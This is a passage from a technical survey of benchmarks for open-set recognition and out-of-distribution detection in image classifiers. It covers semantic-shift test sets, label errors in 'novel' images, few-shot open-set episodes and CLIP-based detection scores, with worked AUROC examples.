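$$\text{AUROC}=\frac1U\sum_{u=1}^{U}\text{AUROC}_u$$

Adding forty more animals to the first ten leaves this average roughly unchanged. It falls only if the new classes look more like the known ones than the first ten did, which openness doesn't measure. Trucks are easy to tell from animals, but *Class Anchor Clustering* (2020) points out that some TinyImageNet classes are closely related in both meaning and appearance.

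Openness makes more sense with the F-measure, the metric Scheirer and colleagues preferred, which combines precision and recall at a fixed threshold. With known images as the positive class, precision falls as more novel images enter the test, so the number of unseen classes does affect the F-measure if each class adds its own images.

### Borrowing novel images from another dataset

When novel images come from another dataset, the camera, resolution and framing change along with the class. Even a near test can have this problem. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide and TinyImageNet images are 64, and different people collected the two datasets in different ways. A detector can reach a high AUROC from any of these differences without responding to the class.

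*ImageNet-OOD* demonstrated this by computing seven familiarity scores on five untrained copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, with random weights. An untrained network has no known classes, so every AUROC should be about 50%. The AUROCs were about 50% on images of new classes from the same source as the known ones. But the scores rated heavily blurred pictures as less familiar than ordinary ones, and noisy pictures as more familiar.

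Trained networks are also sensitive to appearance. In the paper's example, a trained ResNet-50 correctly classified a photograph of an ostrich with nearly 100% confidence. ViM, a score that combines the logits with a part of the representation that is unusual in training images, ranked the photograph above 99% of the novel images. After the researchers zoomed in on the ostrich, the classifier was still correct with 98% confidence, but ViM ranked the photograph above only 61.6% of the novel images.

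OpenOOD divides its CIFAR-10 test sets into near and far groups by image content. *OpenOOD v1.5* found it hard to say which classes were near ImageNet's 1,000 varied ones, so it grouped those test sets by how well detectors did on them instead. The near group contains SSB-hard and NINCO, both discussed below. The far group contains iNaturalist (plants), Textures and OpenImage-O (varied photographs).

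OpenOOD's near and far groups for ImageNet are partly circular. Datasets went into the near group because detectors had low AUROC on them, so a low AUROC on that group can't show that detectors struggle with similar classes. The groups have also changed since the first version of OpenOOD, in which Yang and colleagues had Textures, MNIST and SVHN as the far group for ImageNet and kept iNaturalist and OpenImage-O out of it. So an average over "far" datasets from 2022 is not comparable with one from 2023. Recent descriptions can hide how the ImageNet groups were formed. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) defines near images as "semantically similar but unseen classes", but it is describing OpenOOD's CIFAR tests, and the ImageNet groups were not formed by that definition.

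Vaze and colleagues found that a detector can be worse at detecting crude novelty than subtle novelty. With a CIFAR-100 classifier and the maximum logit, AUROC was 83.3% on house numbers and 77.7% on CIFAR-10 images, but only 73.5% on random noise, which resembles no photograph. This is a counterexample to the view in *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?* (Roady, Hayes and colleagues, 2019), which treats foreign datasets and held-back classes as the same problem at different levels of difficulty.

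### The Semantic Shift Benchmark

Vaze and colleagues built the Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB) to control how much the unseen classes differ in meaning from the known ones. In its largest part, the known classes are the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, and the unseen classes come from a cleaned version of ImageNet-21K with about 11,000 classes.

ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. "Elephant", for example, sits below "placental", which sits below "mammal", "vertebrate" and "animal". Vaze and colleagues defined the distance $d(u,c)$ between two classes as the length of the path between them in this tree. For each candidate class $u$ they added up the distances to all the known classes:

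$$D(u)=\sum_{c=1}^{1000} d(u,c)$$

They then sorted the candidates by this total and took 1,000 classes with high totals as the easy set and 1,000 with low totals as the hard set. Each set has 50,000 images.

An unseen class can have a large total distance from the known classes even when it is very close to one of them. Suppose there are ten known classes, nine birds and a violin. A viola is two steps from the violin and twelve from each bird, so its total is 110. A new bird that is four steps from each known bird and twelve from the violin has a total of 48. The viola would therefore count as easier to reject than the new bird, although violas and violins are very hard to tell apart in a photograph.

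The three smaller parts of the benchmark avoid this by comparing each unseen class with its closest known class. They cover birds, cars and aircraft, and every class within a part is a variety of the same thing. The bird dataset has labels for 312 visible attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. For each species, Vaze and colleagues made a vector $m$ of how often each attribute appears in its images, scaled to length 1. The similarity of an unseen species to the known ones is then

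$$s(u)=\max_{c}\; m_u^{\top} m_c$$

The benchmark's 100 known species were selected from a million sampled choices because they gave the most difficult unseen sets. The other 100 species are divided into an easy, a medium and a hard set.

The aircraft splits use the labels for manufacturer, family and variant. A hard unseen class is a different variant of a known family, such as an Airbus A330-300 when the A330-200 is known. A medium class shares only its manufacturer with a known class, and an easy class has a different manufacturer from every known class. The car splits use the class names. A hard class has the same make, model and body type as a known class but a different year, and an easy class shares only the make.

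Classifiers for birds or cars usually start from a network trained on ImageNet, but ImageNet contains some of the same classes. Vaze and colleagues therefore started from a network trained without labels on photographs of places.

With the maximum logit as the score, AUROC fell from 88.3% on the easy set to 79.3% on the hard set for birds, from 90.7% to 82.3% for aircraft, and from 78.7% to 72.8% for ImageNet. The hard sets here include the medium classes. Vaze and colleagues also increased the number of unseen ImageNet-21K classes from 1,000 to 10,000, choosing them at random rather than by similarity. This lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points, a tenth of the gap between the easy and hard ImageNet sets.

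### Known objects in "novel" images

All of these tests assume that the novel images show no known class. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked this by looking at 400 random images from each test set commonly used with ImageNet-1K. In the subset of Places, a collection of scenes, 59.5% of the images showed something from a known class.

Some of these errors affect a whole class. For example, Places has a class "hayfield" and ImageNet-1K has a class "hay". In other cases the novel class doesn't overlap with a known one, but a known object appears in the picture, such as a plane in a photograph of the sky.

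One such error can lower the AUROC in the earlier example of eight scores. The known images score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and the novel ones score 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so 14 of the 16 pairs are in the right order and AUROC is 0.875. If the "novel" image at 0.6 is actually a hayfield and "hay" is a known class, that image should be excluded. That leaves 12 pairs, 11 of them in the right order, so the correct AUROC is 0.917.

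Suppose a better network recognises the hay and gives the image 0.85, while every other score stays the same. Only one known image still outscores it, so 12 of the 16 pairs count as correct and the benchmark AUROC is 0.75. The published score has dropped by 12.5 points, even though the detector has improved and its AUROC on the three truly novel images is still 0.917.

Bitterwolf and colleagues show this with a photograph of a flying fox, a kind of bat, with oranges in the background. ImageNet-1K has a class for oranges but none for flying foxes. A vision transformer confidently recognised the oranges, which the benchmark counts as an error. The weaker ResNet-50 classified the animal as a squirrel monkey, but with confidence so low that the detector rejected the image, which the benchmark counts as a success.

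For a whole dataset, let $p$ be the share of supposedly novel images that show a known class, $A$ the AUROC on the truly novel images and $B$ the AUROC on the mislabelled ones. Then

$$\text{measured AUROC}=(1-p)\,A+p\,B$$

If the mislabelled images score like any other known images, $B$ is 50%, and even a perfect detector can reach only $1-p/2$. The table gives the shares that Bitterwolf and colleagues found and the resulting maximum for each.

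| Test set | Images showing a known class | Ceiling if $B$ = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 70.3% |
| Species | 57.0% | 71.5% |
| SSB, easy set | 53.4% | 73.3% |
| SSB, hard set | 41.6% | 79.2% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 87.2% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 89.9% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 97.6% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 98.8% |

The 73.3% ceiling is too low in at least one case, since Vaze and colleagues measured 78.7% on their easy ImageNet set. That result requires $B$ to be about 60% or more, so the network must score the mislabelled images as less familiar than ordinary known images. This is plausible because the known object is often small or partly hidden.

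Labelling errors can also shrink the differences between detectors. Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the mislabelled images from their samples and remeasured a vision transformer's FPR95. On Species, a collection of wildlife photographs, FPR95 fell by 25.6 points for the softmax score and 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis distance. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points, respectively. More than 85% of the Species images that one strong detector was counted as wrongly accepting contained an object from a known class.

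NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), built to be a clean test, has 5,879 images in 64 classes, more than half of them from the Species dataset. NINCO's creators chose each class after consulting WordNet's definitions, the iNaturalist website's taxonomy and Wikipedia, then inspected every image themselves and discarded doubtful ones. Some decisions depended on small distinctions. The Sumatran orangutan does not count as novel because the ImageNet class includes the plain word "orangutan", even though the Latin name listed with it refers only to the Bornean species. The northern elephant seal counts as novel because the nearest ImageNet class is "sea lion", and elephant seals lack the external ears that sea lions have.

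NINCO keeps its classes separate, so researchers can see which ones a detector fails on. At the threshold that accepts 95% of known images, the best detector in the study, the Mahalanobis distance on a pretrained vision transformer, accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals as known. It also accepted 84% of the doughnuts, which the classifier often took for bagels. The fur seals can be recognized, since a similar network trained on ImageNet-21K, which does have a fur seal class, named them correctly 92% of the time. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend publishing results for every class as well as the mean.

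OpenOOD's near group for ImageNet combines NINCO, which is clean, with the hard set from the Semantic Shift Benchmark, about two fifths of which may be mislabelled. A gain on the group average is easier to interpret if the paper also reports the result for each dataset.

### What changed when appearance stayed the same

NINCO removes known objects, but its images come from outside ImageNet, so they may still look different from the known images. *ImageNet-OOD* tried to solve both problems by taking images from ImageNet-21K, which shares its collection process with ImageNet-1K, and removing doubtful classes in several steps.

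The researchers began by removing the known classes and everything above or below them in WordNet. They also removed every living thing, because WordNet mixes biological groups with everyday ones. "Herbivore", for instance, contains pictures of cattle but is not above "cattle" in the tree. That left 5,074 classes, too many to compare with 1,000 known classes one by one, so they considered only classes that share a direct parent with a known class, as "coffee maker" does with "microwave", and compared each with its known relatives. After 20 hours of choosing classes and 6 hours of reviewing images, they had 31,807 images in 637 classes.

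They then tested nine familiarity scores on 13 convolutional networks, with OpenImage-O as a comparison. One score, ASH-B, is a newer method that sets the smaller values in the representation to zero before computing the logits.

| Score | AUROC on OpenImage-O | AUROC on ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 84.6% | 79.8% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% |
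| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% |

On OpenImage-O, ASH-B beat the softmax score by 5.5 points. On *ImageNet-OOD*, it did slightly worse than softmax, and none of the nine scores beat softmax by as much as one point. Among the images on which the methods disagreed most, ViM tended to reject those that looked like textures, and ASH-B tended to reject those that contained text. OpenImage-O seems to have more of both.

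The small gain that remained for the maximum logit came from accepting more known images that the classifier had misclassified, not from better rejection of new classes. Its AUROC for separating correctly classified images from novel ones was 86.3%, slightly below the softmax score's 86.9%. For misclassified images, it was 61.8%, against 54.7% for the softmax score. Accepting more misclassified images is little help to anyone who uses a detector to catch errors.

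These results are limited because *ImageNet-OOD* contains no animals or plants and all 13 networks were convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. The Mahalanobis distance trailed the softmax score by 15 points on that test, but clearly beat it on NINCO, which consists mostly of living things, when Bitterwolf and colleagues used a pretrained vision transformer. The two studies used different images and networks, so their results don't contradict each other, but neither test can replace the other. Some newer papers, such as *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), describe both among their datasets.

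### Words and pictures

WordNet is useful for choosing unseen classes because it gives a rule that anyone can repeat and that does not depend on how well any detector does. The hard set that Vaze and colleagues drew with it is harder than the easy set. They measured a gap of 6 points, but the true gap may be larger because the easy set contains more mislabelled images.

WordNet records what words mean, but a detector only gets pictures. "Basin" and "lakeside" are far apart in WordNet's tree, yet many of their photographs are interchangeable. WordNet also separates aqualungs, which are equipment, from scuba divers, who are people, but nearly every ImageNet picture of an aqualung shows a diver wearing one. The attributes in the bird dataset are a better guide because they describe what is visible, though few datasets have close to 312 labelled attributes. Names can be a worse guide than WordNet.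 Vaze and colleagues call the car sets the most troublesome to define, since cars with similar names may not look alike.

An alternative is to measure the distance between the images themselves. *ImageNet-OOD* did this with a network trained without labels on a separate collection of photographs. Novel images far from any known image were easier to detect. But at the same distance, the energy score and ViM gave higher AUROC on drawings, toys and other renditions of known classes than on ordinary photographs of new classes. Image distance therefore mixes changes of class with changes of style, which the benchmark was supposed to separate. It seems best to use WordNet to propose classes and then have people check the images, as *ImageNet-OOD* did.

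A distance measure cannot settle what the known classes are. Vaze and colleagues imagine a classifier that is trained on Labradors and British Shorthair cats and is then shown a poodle and a Sphynx cat. If its classes are breeds, it should reject both animals. If its classes are "dog" and "cat", it should accept both. The training images are consistent with either interpretation. A classifier that has learned 100 bird species has much better evidence that a new species counts as a new class. Vaze and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect a classifier to work out what separates one class from another when it has only four known classes, as in CIFAR+10.

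## How few-shot open-set tests work

Few-shot open-set tests give a detector even less information than CIFAR+10 does, with five known classes and only one or five labelled images of each. *Few-shot Open-set Recognition by Transformation Consistency* (Jeong, Choi and Kim, 2021) gives the example of a photo service that tags the faces of a user's friends and should ask for help when it finds a face that isn't on the friend list.

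### One episode

The most common dataset is mini-ImageNet, which has 100 ImageNet classes with 600 small images each. In the usual split, researchers train a network on 64 "base" classes, use 16 more to choose settings, and keep the last 20 for testing. The network is often ResNet-12, a small relative of ResNet-50.

The test consists of many small tasks called episodes. A standard 1-shot episode has four steps:

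1. Pick five of the 20 test classes at random as known and another five as unseen.
2. Give the detector one labelled image of each known class (five in a 5-shot episode).
3. Pick 15 other images from each of the ten classes as test images.
4. Compute closed-set accuracy on the 75 known images and AUROC on all 150.

The AUROC of one episode therefore comes from 75 × 75 = 5,625 pairs. But the novel images come from only five classes, so if one of those closely resembles a known class, a fifth of the pairs become harder. Reported results are averages over 600 or more episodes.

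The network has never trained on the known classes either. *Model-Agnostic Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition* (Boudiaf, Bennequin and colleagues, 2022) measured how much this matters, using the average representation of each class as its centre. It reported how often an image of another class lay closer to that centre than an image of the class itself. On mini-ImageNet with ResNet-12, this happened 0.9% of the time for base classes and 5.6% for test classes. A detector given the centre of a single test class would therefore have an AUROC of 94.4%. In a 1-shot episode, the detector has to estimate each centre from one image, and a novel image may lie near any of five centres. AUROC in these episodes is mostly between 50% and 77%.

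### Scoring by the nearest prototype

Most methods start from prototypes. The prototype of a known class is the average representation of its $K$ labelled images:

$$p_c=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\phi(x_{c,i})$$

A test image gets the label of the nearest prototype, and the distance to that prototype gives a familiarity score:

$$S(x)=-\min_c\lVert \phi(x)-p_c\rVert$$

Suppose the two known classes are cats and dogs, with two labelled images each, and each image is represented by a pair of numbers. The labelled cats are at (−1, 1) and (1, −1), so their prototype is (0, 0). The labelled dogs are at (4, 1) and (4, −1), so their prototype is (4, 0). The four test images are a cat, a dog, a fox and a truck.

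| Test image | Position | Distance to cat prototype | Distance to dog prototype | Distance score | Softmax score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (known) | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | −1 | 0.88 |
| Dog (known) | (6, 0) | 6 | 2 | −2 | 0.98 |
| Fox (novel) | (4, 3) | 5 | 3 | −3 | 0.88 |
| Truck (novel) | (−5, 0) | 5 | 9 | −5 | 0.98 |

The distance score ranks both known images above both novel ones, so its AUROC is 100%. The softmax score, calculated here from the negative distances, again depends only on the gap between them. That gap is 2 for the cat and the fox and 4 for the dog and the truck, so the softmax score has an AUROC of 50%.

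The same problem occurs in real episodes, but it is milder. Jeong and colleagues tested both scores on tieredImageNet, a larger dataset with 608 ImageNet classes. With the same network and predicted labels, switching from softmax to distance raised 1-shot AUROC from 60.7% to 72.4% and 5-shot AUROC from 65.0% to 79.2%.

### Three ways to prepare for unseen classes

PEELER, the method that Liu, Kang and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition using Meta-Learning*, trains the network on simulated episodes. Each one takes ten base classes and treats five of them as known and five as unseen. The network learns to label the known classes as usual. For images of the pretend-unseen classes, training minimises

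$$L(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{5}p(k\mid x)\log p(k\mid x)$$

where $p(k\mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $k$. This is lowest when all five probabilities are 0.2, so training discourages confident answers on images that fit no known class. PEELER also replaces the plain distance with a Mahalanobis distance that has a separate scale for each class. On mini-ImageNet, the two changes together raised 1-shot AUROC from 58.9% to 61.7% and 5-shot AUROC from 66.0% to 69.9%.

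Jeong and colleagues object that this kind of training depends heavily on which classes play the part of the unseen ones. Their own method, SnaTCHer, needs no pretend-unseen classes. It uses a function $T$ that takes the whole set of prototypes and adjusts them to make the classes easier to tell apart. To score a test image with representation $q$, SnaTCHer finds its predicted class $c$ and swaps the prototype $p_c$ for $q$. It then applies $T$ to the original set $P$ and the altered set $P^q$, and adds up the differences:

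$$d(q)=\sum_{k}\big\lVert T(P^q)_k-T(P)_k\big\rVert$$

If the image really belongs to class $c$, $q$ is close to $p_c$ and the swap should change little. A large $d$ suggests a novel image, so the familiarity score is $-d$.

If $T$ leaves the prototypes unchanged, only the swapped one differs, and $d$ is the distance from $q$ to $p_c$. The nearest-prototype score is therefore a special case of SnaTCHer, so comparing the two shows what the transformation adds. In the 1-shot test on tieredImageNet, the best transformation reached an AUROC of 75.0%, against 72.4% for plain distance and 60.7% for softmax. Switching from softmax to plain distance accounted for almost 12 of the 14 points gained.

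In *Task-Adaptive Negative Envision for Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2020) simulated 45,000 episodes for a detector trained with PEELER's method and found that the best threshold varied widely between episodes. Computing AUROC within each episode hides this problem, as does computing it separately for each novel dataset.

Their method, TANE, generates a threshold for each episode. A small network takes the prototypes of the known classes and produces an extra "negative" prototype $p^-$, which stands for "none of these". TANE rejects an image if

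$$\max_c\,\text{sim}\big(\phi(x),p_c\big)<\text{sim}\big(\phi(x),p^-\big)$$

where sim is cosine similarity. The final version produces five negative prototypes and uses whichever is most similar to the image. Training runs on pairs of episodes in which the known classes of each serve as the unseen classes of the other. This pairing added 0.6 points to 1-shot AUROC on mini-ImageNet. Huang and colleagues also computed the F-measure of the actual decisions, averaged over the five known classes and the rejected group. TANE scored 48.2%, while the detector with a fixed threshold scored 45.3% at the best of four settings.

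### Scoring the test images as a batch

PEELER, SnaTCHer and TANE score one test image at a time. OSLO, introduced by Boudiaf, Bennequin and colleagues in *Open-Set Likelihood Maximization for Few-Shot Learning* (2023), uses all 150 test images of an episode together, an approach called "transductive". The test images have no labels, but 15 of them belong to each known class and could help correct a prototype based on a single labelled image. However, 75 of the 150 belong to no known class and would pull the prototypes in the wrong direction.

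OSLO therefore estimates three things in turn. The weight $\xi_i$, between 0 and 1, expresses how far OSLO treats image $i$ as known. The share $z_{ik}$ expresses how far it assigns the image to class $k$, and $\mu_k$ is the current prototype of that class. Let $\ell_{ik}$ be the log-likelihood of image $i$ under class $k$, which is $-\tfrac12\lVert\phi(x_i)-\mu_k\rVert^2$ plus a constant. One round of updates is

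$$\xi_i\leftarrow\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\lambda_\xi}\sum_k z_{ik}\,\ell_{ik}\right)$$

$$z_{ik}\leftarrow\frac{\exp(\xi_i\,\ell_{ik}/\lambda_z)}{\sum_j\exp(\xi_i\,\ell_{ij}/\lambda_z)}$$

$$\mu_k\leftarrow\frac{\sum_i \xi_i\,z_{ik}\,\phi(x_i)}{\sum_i \xi_i\,z_{ik}}$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constants $\lambda_\xi$ and $\lambda_z$ control how sharp the estimates are. The first update gives a high weight to images near the prototypes of their likely classes. The second divides each image among the classes, almost equally if its weight is near 0. The third moves each prototype to a weighted average of its images. Labelled images keep a weight of 1 and their true class throughout. The value of $\xi_i$ after several rounds is the familiarity score.

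The small example shows why the weights matter. The cat and the truck are both nearer to the cat prototype than to the dog prototype. If both count fully as cats, the cat prototype moves from (0, 0) to (−1, 0), which puts it 4 away from the truck instead of 5, and 2 away from the cat instead of 1. If the cat has a weight of 1 and the truck only 0.1, the prototype moves to about (0.16, 0), slightly closer to the cat and slightly farther from the truck.

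### The 2023 comparison

Boudiaf and colleagues compared OSLO with older methods. The table shows some of their 1-shot results on mini-ImageNet with ResNet-12. SimpleShot is a nearest-prototype classifier with a softmax score. OpenMax is a 2016 open-set method that adjusts a classifier's outputs to assign some probability to an unknown class.

| Method | Scores images as a batch | Accuracy | AUROC | Precision at 90% recall |
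|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | No | – | 70.9% | 58.2% |
| SimpleShot | No | 65.9% | 65.0% | 55.8% |
| OpenMax | No | 65.9% | 71.3% | 58.7% |
| SnaTCHer | No | 67.2% | 70.1% | 58.0% |
| TANE | No | 68.1% | 72.4% | – |
| LaplacianShot | Yes | 70.6% | 53.1% | 52.1% |
| OSLO | Yes | 71.7% | 74.9% | 61.0% |

Nearest neighbour, which measures the distance to labelled images, did about as well as SnaTCHer and came within 1.5 points of TANE. This may be partly because Boudiaf and colleagues subtracted an average from every representation and scaled the result to length 1, which they found helped every method. OpenMax scored 71.3% in their tests but 62.6% in those of Jeong and colleagues, a larger difference than the one between SnaTCHer and OSLO.

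OSLO's precision of 61% looks less impressive than its AUROC, because half of the images in this test are novel and chance precision is therefore 50%. To catch 90% of the 75 novel images, or about 67, OSLO has to flag about 111 images. About 43 of those are known images, which is more than half of the 75 known images in the test. In the 5-shot test, OSLO's AUROC was 82.6% and its precision was 67%, which still means flagging about 44% of the known images.

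LaplacianShot has the second-highest accuracy in the table and an AUROC close to chance. It favors giving the same label to test images with similar representations, which helps when every image belongs to a known class. But 15 images of an unseen class are also similar to one another, so the method can give them all the same wrong label. The familiarity score is the highest class probability, and by the end of the process it is about as high for images of unseen classes as for images of known ones.

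Boudiaf and colleagues examined this effect more closely in 2022 with TIM, another batch method, which adjusts the classifier to make its predictions more confident. Novel images usually start with uncertain predictions, in the range where this adjustment is strongest. TIM therefore raises confidence most on the images whose low confidence would have identified them as novel.

A further experiment tested the parts of OSLO separately. After the first update of the weights, before any prototype had moved, AUROC was 71.8%. Using the batch in the full procedure raised it about three points, to 74.9%. When the researchers left the weights out of the other two updates, so that novel images counted as much as known ones, AUROC was 65.0%, nearly seven points lower than after the first update.

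### What the design fixes in advance

In every standard episode, half of the test images are novel. Unlike a method that scores each image separately, a batch method can come to depend on this proportion. *EOL* (Ochal, Patacchiola and colleagues, 2024) varies the share of novel images while keeping the total at 150. Its batch method, also called EOL, has a setting for the expected share of novel images. The table shows the method's 5-shot results on mini-ImageNet. The last column, calculated from the precision, is the approximate share of known images that EOL rejects to catch 90% of the novel ones.

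| Share of novel images | AUROC | Precision at 90% recall | Known images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 77.9% | 27.1% | 61% |
| 50% | 87.4% | 73.1% | 33% |
| 80% | 89.8% | 94.2% | 22% |

Precision always falls when novel images are rarer, but that explains only part of the drop. If EOL had still rejected 33% of the known images, its precision with 20% novel images would have been about 40%, not 27%. EOL had also become worse at separating known from novel images, as the drop in its AUROC confirms. Nearest neighbour had the same AUROC, 76.2%, in the balanced test and in a test that mixed several shares of novel images. So EOL's lead over it shrank from 11 points to less than 2 when a fifth of the images were novel.

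EOL also worked best when its setting roughly matched the true share of novel images. The best setting was about 0.3 when 20% of the images were novel, 0.5 at 50% and 0.7 at 80%. Someone using EOL on a new stream of images would have to guess that share.

The tests also always supply a batch of test images, whereas a photo service that tags each picture as it arrives may have only one to score. Boudiaf and colleagues found that OSLO's advantage shrank with fewer test images. With one image per known class and five from novel classes, it performed close to a combination of SimpleShot and nearest neighbour, which scores each image separately.

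The number of unseen classes matters less for methods that score images separately. Liu, Kang and colleagues varied it from one to ten while keeping the number of novel images fixed, and PEELER's AUROC hardly changed. Increasing the number of known classes from five to ten had a much larger effect. PEELER's 1-shot AUROC rose from 61.7% to 75.0%, while its accuracy fell from 58.3% to 41.9%. AUROC values from 5-way and 10-way episodes are therefore not comparable.

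For batch methods, the mix of unseen classes matters too. The standard test draws all its novel images from only five classes, which Boudiaf and colleagues call "a very strong assumption". In a second test, they drew the 75 novel images from all the remaining test classes, of which mini-ImageNet has 15. OSLO's accuracy rose and its AUROC fell, but it remained the best method they tested. LaplacianShot did better than in the standard test.

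The standard design takes known and unseen classes from the same dataset. Jeong and colleagues tried other combinations with a version of SnaTCHer trained on tieredImageNet. In the ordinary 5-shot test, AUROC was 82.0%. When they replaced the unseen classes with bird species from another dataset, it rose to 91.8%. When both the known and unseen classes were bird species, it fell to 72.0%.

### What the error margins cover

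Papers in this field usually print a margin after each result. Huang and colleagues report a 1-shot AUROC of 72.41 ± 0.72 for TANE on mini-ImageNet, where the margin is a 95% confidence interval over 600 episodes. The spread between single episodes must be much larger. Its standard deviation is about

$$\frac{0.72\times\sqrt{600}}{1.96}\approx 9\text{ points}$$

so an episode with an AUROC of 63% or 81% would be nothing unusual.

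The margin accounts for the random draw of those 600 episodes but not for the choice of the 20 test classes, which stay the same throughout. Each test class is unseen in about 150 of the 600 episodes. Running 60,000 episodes would shrink the margin to 0.07 without adding any new classes. The margin also excludes the variation from retraining the network. Ochal and colleagues repeated their tests with seven random seeds and 1,000 episodes each, but used the same trained network every time.

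Boudiaf and colleagues report ± 0.79 as the largest standard deviation in 1-shot AUROC for any method. If AUROC varies by around nine points between single episodes, this figure is more likely to be the uncertainty of the average. OSLO's lead of 2.5 points over TANE is larger than either method's margin, but OSLO's figure comes from a new experiment and TANE's from its own paper. Running both methods on the same episodes would give a better estimate of the difference.

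### The tests since 2023

OSLO's results are no longer the best on mini-ImageNet. In the standard 5-shot test, Ochal and colleagues measured an AUROC of 87.2% for EOL and 82.6% for OSLO. *Hyperbolic Dual Feature Augmentation for Open-Environment* (2025) trains with artificial representations of unseen classes and reports 76.5% for 1-shot and 84.6% for 5-shot episodes. Its 1-shot result is higher than OSLO's, but its 5-shot result is lower than EOL's, and its comparison table includes neither method. The table also leaves out plain nearest-neighbour distance, which reached 70.9% in 2023. It does include a nearest-prototype classifier at 51.8%, the same figure that Jeong and colleagues published in 2021 using a softmax score. The new method's 1-shot result is almost 25 points above that figure but fewer than six above nearest-neighbour distance.

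In the 2025 paper, the share of novel test images is also fixed at half. Its open-set metrics are calculated by treating the 75 test images with the highest novelty scores as novel, but in practice nobody would know how many images are novel.

Other recent papers change the task. *Few-Shot Generalized Category Discovery With Retrieval-Guided Decision Boundary Enhancement* (2025) sorts unlabelled images into specific new classes rather than only rejecting unfamiliar ones. *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (2026) applies the test to actions instead of objects.

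Mini-ImageNet remains in use for ordinary few-shot classification, without unseen classes. *A Novel Lightweight Multi-Scale Branching Encoder for Few-Shot Image Classification* (November 2026) still averages accuracy over 600 episodes. In the paper's rerun of a standard prototype method, accuracy was 1.1 points below the published figure for 1-shot episodes and 2.1 points below for 5-shot. The paper's own method beat the rerun by 4.5 and 3.3 points, so its gains would have looked smaller against the published figures.

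Papers that test on mini-ImageNet don't always use the same test classes. *Query-Conditioned Prototype Adaptation for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (September 2026) departs from the usual split by sorting the 100 classes by their WordNet identifiers and testing on the last 20. It also starts from a network pretrained on ImageNet, the source of all 100 classes, and acknowledges that this network may already have been trained on the test classes. Vision-language models such as CLIP may have been too, since their training sets contain far more images.

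## Few-shot tests with vision-language models

"Few-shot" also refers to a much larger test, which *LoCoOp* (2023) and many later papers use. All 1,000 ImageNet classes are known. The model is usually CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images. Researchers adapt it with up to 16 labelled images per class. A "5-shot" detector therefore has 5,000 labelled images in the ImageNet test, compared with 25 in a five-class episode. The novel images come from four other datasets: iNaturalist (plants), SUN and Places (both scenes), and Textures.

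| | Five-class episode | ImageNet test with CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Known classes | 5, redrawn for every episode | 1,000, always the same |
| Labelled images at 1 shot | 5 | 1,000 |
| Names of the known classes | Usually not used | Used |
| Novel images | Held-back classes of the same dataset | Four other datasets |
| Earlier training of the network | 64 base classes | 400 million captioned images |
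| Results averaged over | 600 or more episodes | Four datasets and a few training runs |
| Usual 1-shot AUROC | 50–77% | 90–93% |

An AUROC of 93% on the ImageNet test is therefore no evidence that a detector is better than OSLO, which reached 74.9% in five-class episodes. *Unknown Text Learning for CLIP-based Few-shot Open-Set Recognition* tested a CLIP-based method, UTL, on five-class episodes from mini-ImageNet. UTL reached a 1-shot AUROC of 87.1%, 12 points above OSLO, and an accuracy of 89.9%, against OSLO's 71.7%. The paper credits both the pretrained model and its own method for the higher AUROC, but the comparison can't separate their effects.

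### Matching an image to class names

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and its training moved the vector of each image close to the vector of its caption. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, used this to detect novel images without any labelled examples. Their method, maximum concept matching (MCM), turns the sentence "this is a photo of a dog" into a vector $t_k$ for the class "dog", and does the same for every other known class. With $s_k(x)$ for the cosine similarity between the image's vector and $t_k$, the familiarity score is

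$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x)=\max_k\frac{e^{s_k(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{s_j(x)/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ is normally 1. This is the softmax score with similarities in place of logits, and the class names act as prototypes.

In ordinary classifiers, softmax often discards information that the maximum logit keeps. Ming and colleagues argue that softmax helps with CLIP, because a novel image tends to be about equally similar to all the known names. Suppose a photograph of a cat has a similarity of 0.28 to "cat" and 0.12 to each of the other 999 names, while a photograph of a fox, which is not a known class, has 0.29 to "dog" and 0.20 to each of the others. Ranking by highest similarity alone would put the fox above the cat. MCM, which applies softmax to the similarities, correctly ranks the cat higher, with a score of 0.00117 against 0.00109 for the fox. Both scores are small because the probability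 is spread over 1,000 names.

For MCM, "novel" means that the image's class is not on the list of names, even if CLIP's training data included that class. A short list makes the task easy. With ten known ImageNet classes, average AUROC over the four novel datasets was 99.8%, and with 100 it was 94.5%. With all 1,000, later papers measured about 90.8%. The variety of the classes also matters, since a list of 200 bird species gave 98.7%.

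### Learning the prompt

CoOp, a 2022 method for classification, replaces the words "a photo of a" with vectors that it learns from the labelled images. The prompt for class $c$ is

$$[v_1,\dots,v_L,w_c]$$

where $w_c$ stands for the class name and all classes share $v_1,\dots,v_L$. Training adjusts these vectors to make the correct class more probable and leaves both encoders unchanged. With four vectors of 512 numbers each, CoOp learns only 2,048 numbers.

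Better classification did not reliably improve detection. Lu, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *FA*, reran CoOp four times with the MCM score. Average AUROC was 90.0% with one image per class and 91.5% with 16, compared with 90.7% for MCM without labelled images.

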